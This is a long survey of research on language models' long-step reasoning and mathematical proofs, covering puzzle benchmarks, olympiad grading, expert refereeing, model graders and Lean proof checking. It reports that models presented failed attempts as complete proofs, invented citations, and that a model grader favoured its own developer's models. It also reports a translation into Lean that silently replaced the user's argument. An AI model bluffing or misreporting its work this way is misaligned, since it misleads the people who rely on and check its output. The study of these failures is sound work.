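*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four. It did worst on five pairs with a boat for three, which has far fewer solutions. The study also split Tower of Hanoi into stages to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making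 legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli gave their models an explicit rule for every Hanoi move and saw the same decline as the number of moves grew. They attribute the decline to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to carry it out.

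These results support the conclusion that the tested models could often state a correct procedure but could not follow it reliably for hundreds of steps, which is a narrower claim than the Apple paper's title makes. Asking for a program avoids the problem because a computer carries out the steps, as in the SCOPE experiment, whereas a model that writes a proof in ordinary language has to carry them out itself.

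None of the models in these puzzle studies is current. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards are free of the problem, but the magazine reports no test results for this claim. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that the Apple researchers had found the limit of how far a model's training lets it follow steps, and the magazine notes that newer models seem to have pushed this limit further. The large differences between models in the addition task fit that view and are a good reason not to treat the 2025 collapse points as permanent.

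### Contradictions with earlier text

A long text can also contradict something written many pages earlier. Such contradictions are easiest to count when a program has a complete list of the facts, as in Serval's experiment. Each record in the experiment contained a four-character code, and the model had to report whether that code had appeared earlier, so a wrong answer contradicted text already in the context.

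Over 400 steps, the chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Two kinds of error contributed:

- **False repeats.** The model wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases afterwards.
- **Missed repeats.** For codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It missed 20 of 80 at a distance of 150 steps and 8 of 80 at a distance of 300.

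So the model did not get worse at recognising recent codes, but the later part of the task included longer distances and many more codes to confuse. The experiment cannot separate the effects of distance and the number of codes from the effect of text length. These figures are for Qwen3-8B, and the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had lower error rates.

Adding context to prevent one contradiction can cause another. Listing the earlier codes before each step roughly halved the error rate for repeats, but it made the model lose count in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text before each step also disrupted the count every time.

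For conversations, Serval cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which found that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn.

Contradictions in reasoning transcripts need to be counted differently, because a useful correction contradicts what came before it. In von Recum and colleagues' undisturbed transcripts, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues used puzzle simulators to check every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its transcripts. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, wrong solutions usually came first. The incompatible answers in such a transcript are a damaging inconsistency only if the model keeps relying on a claim it has rejected.

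The ledger's error rates do not carry over to stories and reports, where no program has a full list of the facts. Someone has to judge whether two passages conflict or whether, for instance, a character has changed their mind. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the text. A report of 1,000 sentences has about 500,000 pairs of sentences, and one of 10,000 sentences has about 50 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but if one in a million conflicted, the shorter report would contain about 0.5 contradictions on average and the longer one about 50. Comparing pairs would still miss contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined, like those about the heights of Ann, Ben and Carl.

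## Long mathematical proofs and how well they are graded

Contradictions are hard to count in stories and reports, but readers can check a mathematical proof by looking for the first step that does not follow. Mathematical olympiads are a good source of tests because contestants must write full proofs and graders follow an agreed mark scheme. Research problems are harder to grade, since there may be no published proof to compare with.

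### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42 across the six problems.

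| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| Seven other models | 0.9 to 2.0 |

The best score was 30% of the available points, and the top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Only one of the 168 solutions from the other seven models received full marks. The top scores may be slightly inflated, because all of the top four models except Gemini 2.5 Pro became available after the problems came out and could have been trained on solutions.

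Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete proofs. One might expect this after training on text in which the word "Proof" is nearly always followed by a proof. Two of o3's attempts were exceptions and included an admission that it had no rigorous solution.

The graders also recorded the first error in each failed solution, which was most often faulty logic. For example, o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". Other solutions relied on unproved assumptions or a strategy that could not work. Most of the models calculated well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it often invented references, and all four of its attempts at problem 6 cited works the graders could not find.

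### A proof with one bad step

Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. Contestants had to prove that P has a nonreal root.

Petrov and colleagues published part of an attempt by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In condensed form, it runs:

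1. Suppose that all the roots of P are real.
2. Choose the roots 1, 2, …, n, so that P(x) = c(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n).
3. Then Q(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides P, and none of its coefficients is zero.
4. This contradicts what the problem says about P.
5. So P has a root that is not real.

The error is in step 2. The problem supplies P, so the model may not choose P's real roots, and the proof has to work whatever they are. The argument shows only that one particular polynomial does not meet the problem's conditions.

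With other roots, the same choice of Q can fail. Suppose n is 3, k is 2 and the roots are 1, −1 and 2. The first two roots give Q(x) = x² − 1, whose x coefficient is zero, so there is no contradiction. A different pair works here, because (x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2 has no zero coefficient. A valid proof must show that some suitable choice exists for every list of roots, which is the difficult part of the problem.

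The error is a form of equivocation. In steps 1 and 5, P stands for any polynomial that meets the conditions, but in steps 2 and 3 it stands for one specific example. A reader who checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong, and the conclusion is true. The model's average score on this problem was zero.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar leap on the same problem. It showed that a quantity must be zero for one index, then wrote "Continuing this logic" and concluded that the quantity was zero for every index.

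### Right answers without proofs

Problem 5 shows how much easier an answer can be than a proof. It asks which positive integers k make

(1/(n + 1)) × Σ C(n, i)ᵏ

a whole number for every positive integer n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n and the sum runs from i = 0 to n. For n = 2, the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is whole only if k is even. A few more trials suggest that every even k works, and this turns out to be correct. A test that checks only answers would give full credit at this point, but the olympiad also requires a proof that even values work for every n. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

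QwQ, a model from Alibaba, correctly identified the even numbers but scored zero. It replaced its answer with the single number 2, citing a requirement for a boxed answer that the problem does not contain. Petrov and colleagues trace this habit to reinforcement learning, in which a program reads the final answer from a box. DeepSeek-R1 also got the answer wrong. For k = 4 and n = 7, it calculated the sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016 and wrongly ruled out k = 4.

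### Olympiad results since 2025

Four months after the USAMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO. Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the competition's coordinators graded Google's. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

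Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that this was a smaller advance than it seemed. In March, models such as o3-mini already appeared to have much of what they needed to solve several USAMO problems, so small improvements could raise scores a lot. MathArena also tested publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and solved one problem when it could submit the best of four attempts.

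By the 2026 IMO, cheap models could also reach the gold standard. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reports a test of eight models in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. The graders did not know which model had written each proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff, for about 12 cents. Cline adds that perfect runs by leading models had already received wide coverage. In the 2025 USAMO test, OpenAI's o1-pro had cost $228 for four attempts at each problem and averaged 1.2 points. DeepSeek's score comes from a single run in a company's own test, so the exact number means little, but the improvement since early 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

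The best models have therefore almost closed the gap between final answers and proofs on olympiad problems, since a model with a perfect proof score cannot score higher on answers. Smaller models such as QED-Nano still have a gap. Even with its largest computing budget, QED-Nano scored about 20 percentage points higher on final answers than on proofs, though the two tests used different problems. There is little recent data on both scores for the same problems.

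### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. If someone places n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, C/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra part must shrink in this way for every arrangement.

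OpenAI (2026) announced a proof that Erdős was wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's construction can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi with whole a and b. The new proof replaces them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. It uses advanced results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

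The model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. Quanta Magazine asked whether a method such as checking in Lean had helped produce the proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. At that point, confidence in the result came from expert readers, as it does for most published mathematics.

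This is good evidence that a model can write a long, valid argument in ordinary mathematical language, but much weaker evidence of how often a model does so. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement doesn't give the number of failures.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools in the proof were already known, although their use on this problem appears to be new. Jacob Tsimerman, a co-author of the companion paper, thinks AI has an advantage because it can pursue difficult lines of argument for longer than mathematicians can. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so a model whose output merely matched the majority opinion would probably have supported it too.

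### What expert referees found

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems with no published solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports its June 2026 test, in which four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two experts read each solution.

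A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees could count a mathematical error as minor only if they were confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it without further review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. For two others, the best solutions needed major revisions, and on the last, a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

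The errors resembled those from the USAMO. Solutions often covered routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some claimed that a key result followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it.

One example is a problem in probability. Suppose that several shareholders own fractions of a company that add up to 1, and each votes yes independently with probability p. For which values of p is the probability that the yes voters own at least a fraction p of the company at least p, however the shares are divided? The value 0.4 fails because, if three shareholders own equal parts, at least two must vote yes, and the probability of that is 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

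The system from the University of California, Los Angeles, based its solution on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. The referees found a counterexample to the lemma, and the lemma did not seem to appear in the cited sources. All three referees recommended rejection, although other parts of the solution were correct. On the same problem, the ProofCouncil system proved the inequality for an apparently new family of values of p, and its solution passed.

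Systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three solved a geometry problem by adapting the problem author's earlier proof of a related result, and two of these solutions reused his labels without citing the paper. This fits Subbarao Kambhampati's view that models retrieve and adapt what they have seen. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees, so not every success came from adapting a close precedent.

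First Proof (2026) repeated the test in October with ten new problems. It introduced negative marks for wrong solutions, so that a system with no proof would score higher by submitting nothing. The table compares OpenAI's best public model on its own with ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to that model and a few others.

| System | Solved in June | Cost in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
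|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

Each October problem was solved by at least one system, but a system built on Kimi K3, a model with public weights, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. Gold-level olympiad scores from a model with public weights therefore do not imply that such models can reliably write research proofs.

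These results give a rough failure rate for research proofs. In June, half of the ten solutions from OpenAI's model failed. The rate on ordinary research questions could be lower, because the organisers chose problems that several leading models could not solve in a preliminary test of up to 30 minutes. The rate is also very uncertain because each test had only ten problems.

### A large batch of open problems

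A much larger sample appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) described the release four days later. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. It claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42%.

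By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs (0.8%) and repaired 14 others (3.8%). These figures don't measure how many proofs would fail expert review, because nobody could have refereed that many papers in four days. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. The release also left out the problems for which the model had no result to offer, about nine-tenths of the total, so it can't show how often the model wrote a faulty proof during its attempts.

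### Models as graders

Experts take a long time to read proofs, so researchers often use models to grade them, including when the grades serve as rewards in training. If a proof only looks valid and the grader cannot find the bad step, it will give the proof high marks.

In early attempts at automatic grading, language models gave proofs too many marks. In the 2025 USAMO study, Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade proofs, giving them the mark scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. Human graders had awarded QwQ an average of 1.2 points out of 42, but o3-mini awarded it 23.8. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI, giving them an average of 8.5 points too many, compared with 2.8 for the other models.

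The choice of grading method matters a good deal. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) studied this using 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. The results depended on the model, the instructions and whether the grader had a mark scheme and a reference solution. The paper also introduced a grading method called ProofGrader.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test by taking correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planting errors that should lose particular marks. This gave 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. About a third of the errors were logical gaps, and nearly a quarter were misapplied theorems. Two experts graded the solutions. They gave the same grade as each other 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

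To measure agreement, the researchers used **quadratic weighted kappa**. It compares the differences between two graders' marks with the differences expected if the marks were paired at random:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives a score of i while the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen if their scores were paired at random. Squaring the difference makes one disagreement of four points count as much as sixteen disagreements of one point. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

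Suppose an expert gives four solutions 0, 2, 5 and 7 points. The table shows kappa for three other graders. The factor of 49 cancels out, so comparing the average squared differences is enough.

| Other grader's marks | Average squared difference | Average over all possible pairings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.96 |
| 5, 6, 7, 7 | 11.25 | 15.5 | 0.27 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0 |

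The grader who gives 5, 6, 7 and 7 never ranks a worse solution above a better one, but still has a low kappa because the marks are too generous. Kappa therefore suits this problem better than a simple correlation, which is largely unaffected by overly generous marks.

The two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues evaluated 20 models, counting some both with and without extended reasoning. Even with a mark scheme and a reference solution, none reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53. This setting is closer to research, where a referee has no model answer.

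Most models gave too many points when they had the mark scheme. GPT-5 gave about one too many on average, and the older GPT-4o gave about three. Some smaller models graded better without the scheme. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the scheme made them more likely to award most of each line's points for text that resembled what the line described.

Their own method, MABGrader, makes the model consider every possible grade. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are. To decide which grade to examine next, a program picks the one with the highest value of

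average rating + c√(2 ln t/N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the judge has already examined that grade, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for grades that the judge has seldom examined, so the program does not settle on an early favourite too soon. Problems of this type are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines with different unknown payouts.

The table compares kappa for MABGrader and for ProofGrader, with the most common of 16 grades used for the latter.

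| Model | ProofGrader | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The average relative gain was 26.4%, but the best grader did not improve, and every grader scored below the experts. The method also needs a reference solution and a mark scheme, so it cannot be used to check a proof of a new theorem.

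There are only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little. The planted errors are also in otherwise correct human proofs, which may make them harder to notice than models' own errors. Models seem to do better at the simpler task of deciding whether a solution is acceptable when given the right answer. One filter that does this agreed with a stronger model's manually corrected verdicts on 93.5% of 200 solutions.

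### Quality beyond correctness

That filter comes from Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, which compares how useful models' correct proofs are to a reader. Its benchmark, ProofRank, contains 382 competition problems and measures five properties:

- **Conciseness:** how little of the text another model can remove without changing the argument.
- **Computational ease:** how far the proof avoids long calculations and lists of cases.
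- **Cognitive simplicity:** how easy the ideas are to follow.
- **Diversity:** how many different techniques the model uses across four attempts.
- **Adaptivity:** whether the model can write a correct proof with a technique that the user requests.

The researchers compared two models on a problem only if both had solved it, because models that failed often wrote elegant but incorrect proofs, which would have raised the scores of weak models.

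Most of the five properties were only weakly related to accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and relied least on calculation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested technique. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Prompt instructions could change how concise, computational and simple the proofs were, but often made somewhat fewer of them correct.

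Research proofs can also be correct but hard to read. In the October test, First Proof marked exposition separately, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for it, even though nine out of ten were correct. Poor exposition slows refereeing, and pages of routine detail may make it harder to notice that the difficult step is missing.

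## Proof checkers and the meaning of formal statements

Unlike a human referee, a proof checker never skips a step, but it can check only proofs written in a formal language. The results below all use Lean, whose users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems.

### A short proof in Lean

The following proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
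    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ j, a + b = 2 * j := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. They introduce two natural numbers, a and b, each assumed to be twice some number. The conclusion is that a + b is also twice some number. The two "obtain" lines name the halves k and m. The last line gives k + m as half of the sum and calls a program named omega to prove that a + b = 2(k + m).

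Omega is a tactic, a program that constructs part of a proof. Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, so Lean passes the finished proof to its **kernel**, a much smaller program that checks it against the rules of logic. A proof of "A implies B" works like a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof uses this function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A. Using the function is the step in Hilbert's definition that derives B from A and "A implies B".

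Suppose a model makes a common student mistake and writes "Let a = 2k and b = 2k. Then a + b = 4k, which is even." The conclusion is true and the algebra is right, but the argument equivocates by using k for both half of a and half of b, so it covers only the case where a and b are equal. In Lean, the last line would use k + k instead of k + m, and omega would have to prove that a + b = 2(k + k). If a is 2 and b is 4, then k is 1 and the equation becomes 6 = 4, so omega fails and Lean reports an error. Calling both halves k would not help, because Lean would still treat them as two separate numbers.

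Lean gives formal statements fixed meanings that do not depend on the language model. A symbol such as "+" can mean addition of whole numbers in one place and of real numbers in another, but Lean replaces it with a specific definition before the kernel checks the proof. Similarly, the kernel uses the definition of "even" in the file, regardless of what the word means inside the model.

### Guaranteed proofs from guesses

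Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a theorem are valid and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the model has a 99.3% chance of writing at least one valid proof, and Lean will reject all the invalid ones. If a language model judged the proofs instead and accepted every valid proof and 1% of invalid ones, about half of the accepted proofs would be invalid. More attempts would not improve that proportion.

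Developers can also use the checker during training. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system around Lean, which acts as "an incorruptible referee" while the system searches for a proof. Unlike a reward for a correct final answer, a reward based on Lean's check requires every step of the proof to be valid.

The guarantee has conditions. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file can still compile with a warning. Authors can also add their own axioms. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) lists a few other ways to introduce unsound content, including a command called native_decide, which relies on compiled code that the kernel does not check. A reader can detect such gaps by running "#print axioms", which lists every axiom that a theorem ultimately relies on. For the main results in *Lean-Verified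 No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper, the command lists only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel could contain a bug, so some researchers check a proof with more than one kernel. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes checking the proof with a second, independent kernel called Nanoda and using a separate tool to compare the theorem's statement with the intended one. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that had 17 million lines of Lean, according to *ProofVMM* (2026). *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) records that six kernels accepted the proof and that it used only the standard axioms. Nobody could referee 17 million lines by hand, but someone who trusts the kernels needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

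The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", which means a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, which anyone can now check. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The unit distance proof, which experts had checked by reading it, has also had a full Lean version since June. According to a mathematician's essay reposted by skybrian, an OpenAI model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean for it in three weeks.

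In October 2026, OpenAI released another computer-checked proof, which shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

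A checker can establish that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A list of numbers is bounded if some fixed number C is at least as large as all of them. Here is a plausible attempt to define this in Lean, followed by a proof that the square numbers are bounded:

```
def Bounded (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ n, ∃ C, f n ≤ C

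theorem squares_bounded : Bounded (fun n => n * n) :=
  fun n => ⟨n * n, Nat.le_refl (n * n)⟩
```

Lean accepts the proof, although the square numbers grow without bound. The mistake is in the definition, which requires that for every n there is some C at least as large as f(n). This lets C change with n, so C can be f(n), and every sequence counts as bounded. The correct definition, "∃ C, ∀ n, f n ≤ C", reverses the order of the quantifiers, so a single C has to work for every n. Both definitions are valid Lean, and the kernel cannot check which one the author intended, so someone has to read the definition.

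Errors of this kind also occur in serious work. On the forum Lean Zulip (2026), Tomas Skrivan examined an existing Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem in January and concluded that it was probably wrong. He pointed out, among other things, that the time up to which a solution lasts was a real number. He was presumably concerned that the formal problem asked for a solution only up to some finite time, which is much easier to provide than one that lasts forever.

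A formal statement can also match the official problem but not the one experts had in mind. OpenAI's proof establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid, and it relies on that force. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup occurs. Checking the proof could not show which version mattered more. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge closed this gap by releasing a proof, also checkable by computer, that a blowup can occur without an outside force.

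For Yang–Mills theory, the definitions are harder to write. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that PhysLean, a Lean library for physics, has no definition of a quantum field theory yet. Anyone who formalises a theorem about such theories may therefore have to write the definition too, and physicists have to judge whether it is the right one.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) discusses a group that OpenAI's model constructed to disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Irving Kaplansky. By a known theorem, the group would also be "non-sofic", which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. The Lean statement leaves this out, so the check does not cover it. A related paper, *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), includes a table that matches its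 theorems with their Lean versions and notes where the two differ. For example, one formal definition requires a degree of at least 7 instead of 5.

### Translating proofs into Lean

**Autoformalisation** is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. It is easy to check that a translation compiles, but one that compiles may still be unfaithful to the original. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* describes a partial remedy. One model translates each Lean statement back into literal English, and a second compares the result with the original, looking for problems such as a missing assumption or a misplaced quantifier (for example, in the definition of "bounded"). Both steps depend on language models, so a match is evidence that the translation is faithful but does not guarantee it.

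The translated proof can also differ from the original even if the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this fact, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean never checked the user's argument.

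When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it usually keeps revising the Lean proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof is wrong, Lean will never accept a faithful translation, so this process tends to produce a proof that uses a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work:

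- **A weaker estimate.** A lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function up to order m, using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5. The paper adds up terms that shrink with the third power of a frequency, while the Lean proof uses the fourth power, which costs one more derivative.
- **A different argument.** For a bound on the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof avoids a theorem that the paper cites and reaches a different bound by another route.

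Neither mismatch casts doubt on the final theorem, because the kernel checked the whole Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the paper needs its own peer review. This matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, since the version they cite may not be the one that Lean checked.

They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in general, so no translator can be perfect for all possible texts. The proof does not establish how often translators fail on ordinary papers, just as programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop.

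### The dispute over the Connes conjecture

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by an unreleased model, each with a Lean proof. thezvi quotes the announcement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One result was a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes published in 1982. Mathematicians can construct an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, but the construction may lose some information about the group. Connes conjectured that for a certain class of very rigid groups, the algebra determines the group. A counterexample is a group in this class that has the same algebra as a different group.

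In September, J. L. Nielsen disputed the result in a paper. According to the abstract, which the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent ways it fails. Nielsen also says in the abstract that he formalised both obstructions in Lean without errors or "sorry", and that the conjecture remains open.

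Both sides appealed to Lean. If both sets of files pass the kernel with only the standard axioms, all their formal theorems are proved and cannot contradict each other unless Lean's axioms are inconsistent. The disagreement must then be about what the formal statements mean. OpenAI's statement might not express the failure of Connes's conjecture, or Nielsen's obstructions might not apply to OpenAI's groups. A specialist has to settle this by comparing the definitions on each side, since compiling the files again cannot.

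Independent evidence strongly suggests that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed another counterexample with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. He used Lean for selected parts of the argument and checked the resulting material himself. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, also lists a conditional formalisation of his counterexample, which assumes some results without proving them.

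Zhou explains that both constructions combine a group H with a commutative group D. The von Neumann algebra depends on D only through a space of points on which H acts, and two different groups D can produce equivalent spaces. As an analogy for how the groups can differ, the four two-digit binary numbers can be added with or without carrying. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10, and 01 must be added four times to return to 00. Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00, so two additions are enough. Similarly, only one group in OpenAI's basic pair contains elements that take four steps to return to the start. Zhou instead keeps D the same and changes how H acts on it.

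Weisstein's reference entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved. If Nielsen were right about OpenAI's construction, Zhou's two groups would still refute the conjecture, but the answer to a separate question by the mathematician Sorin Popa would be in doubt. OpenAI's construction answers that question by giving an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra, while Zhou's groups do not answer it.

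### Can a model's proof justify a theorem?

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that proofs generated by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They accept that such a proof could give someone very good reason to believe a theorem, but an expert's word could do the same without being a proof.

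Their argument adapts the **rule-following paradox**, which the philosopher Saul Kripke developed from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules. Kripke imagined a function called "quus", which agrees with addition for all the sums that anyone has done so far but gives a different result for larger numbers. Past sums cannot show whether somebody has learned addition or quus. Tanswell and Berg apply this to models as follows:

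1. A model learns from a finite number of examples and extends the pattern to new cases.
2. However many of its outputs people have checked, it may have learned a pattern that differs from theirs in a case they have not checked. It might, for example, treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.
3. Past reliability therefore makes the next proof only probably correct.

They compare this with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random trials to check whether a number is prime. A number that is not prime passes each trial with probability at most 1/4, so its probability of passing 20 trials is less than one in a trillion. Mathematicians still do not regard passing these trials as a proof that a number is prime. A model's record is weaker evidence in one way, because no theorem limits the model's error rate. A model that has learned a wrong rule may also repeat the same mistake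 every time, whereas the trials of the Miller–Rabin test are independent.

One objection is that human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows that such differences between people are rare and easy to correct. Models, by contrast, already respond in strange, unpredictable ways. This is a fair reason to trust a mathematician more than a model with a short record. But it makes trust depend on experience, and a model could also build a long record of agreement, so the reply does not support the word "never". Human proofs do not provide certainty either. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and Tanswell and Berg note that mathematicians who worked on it expect it to contain many errors but believe they could fix them.

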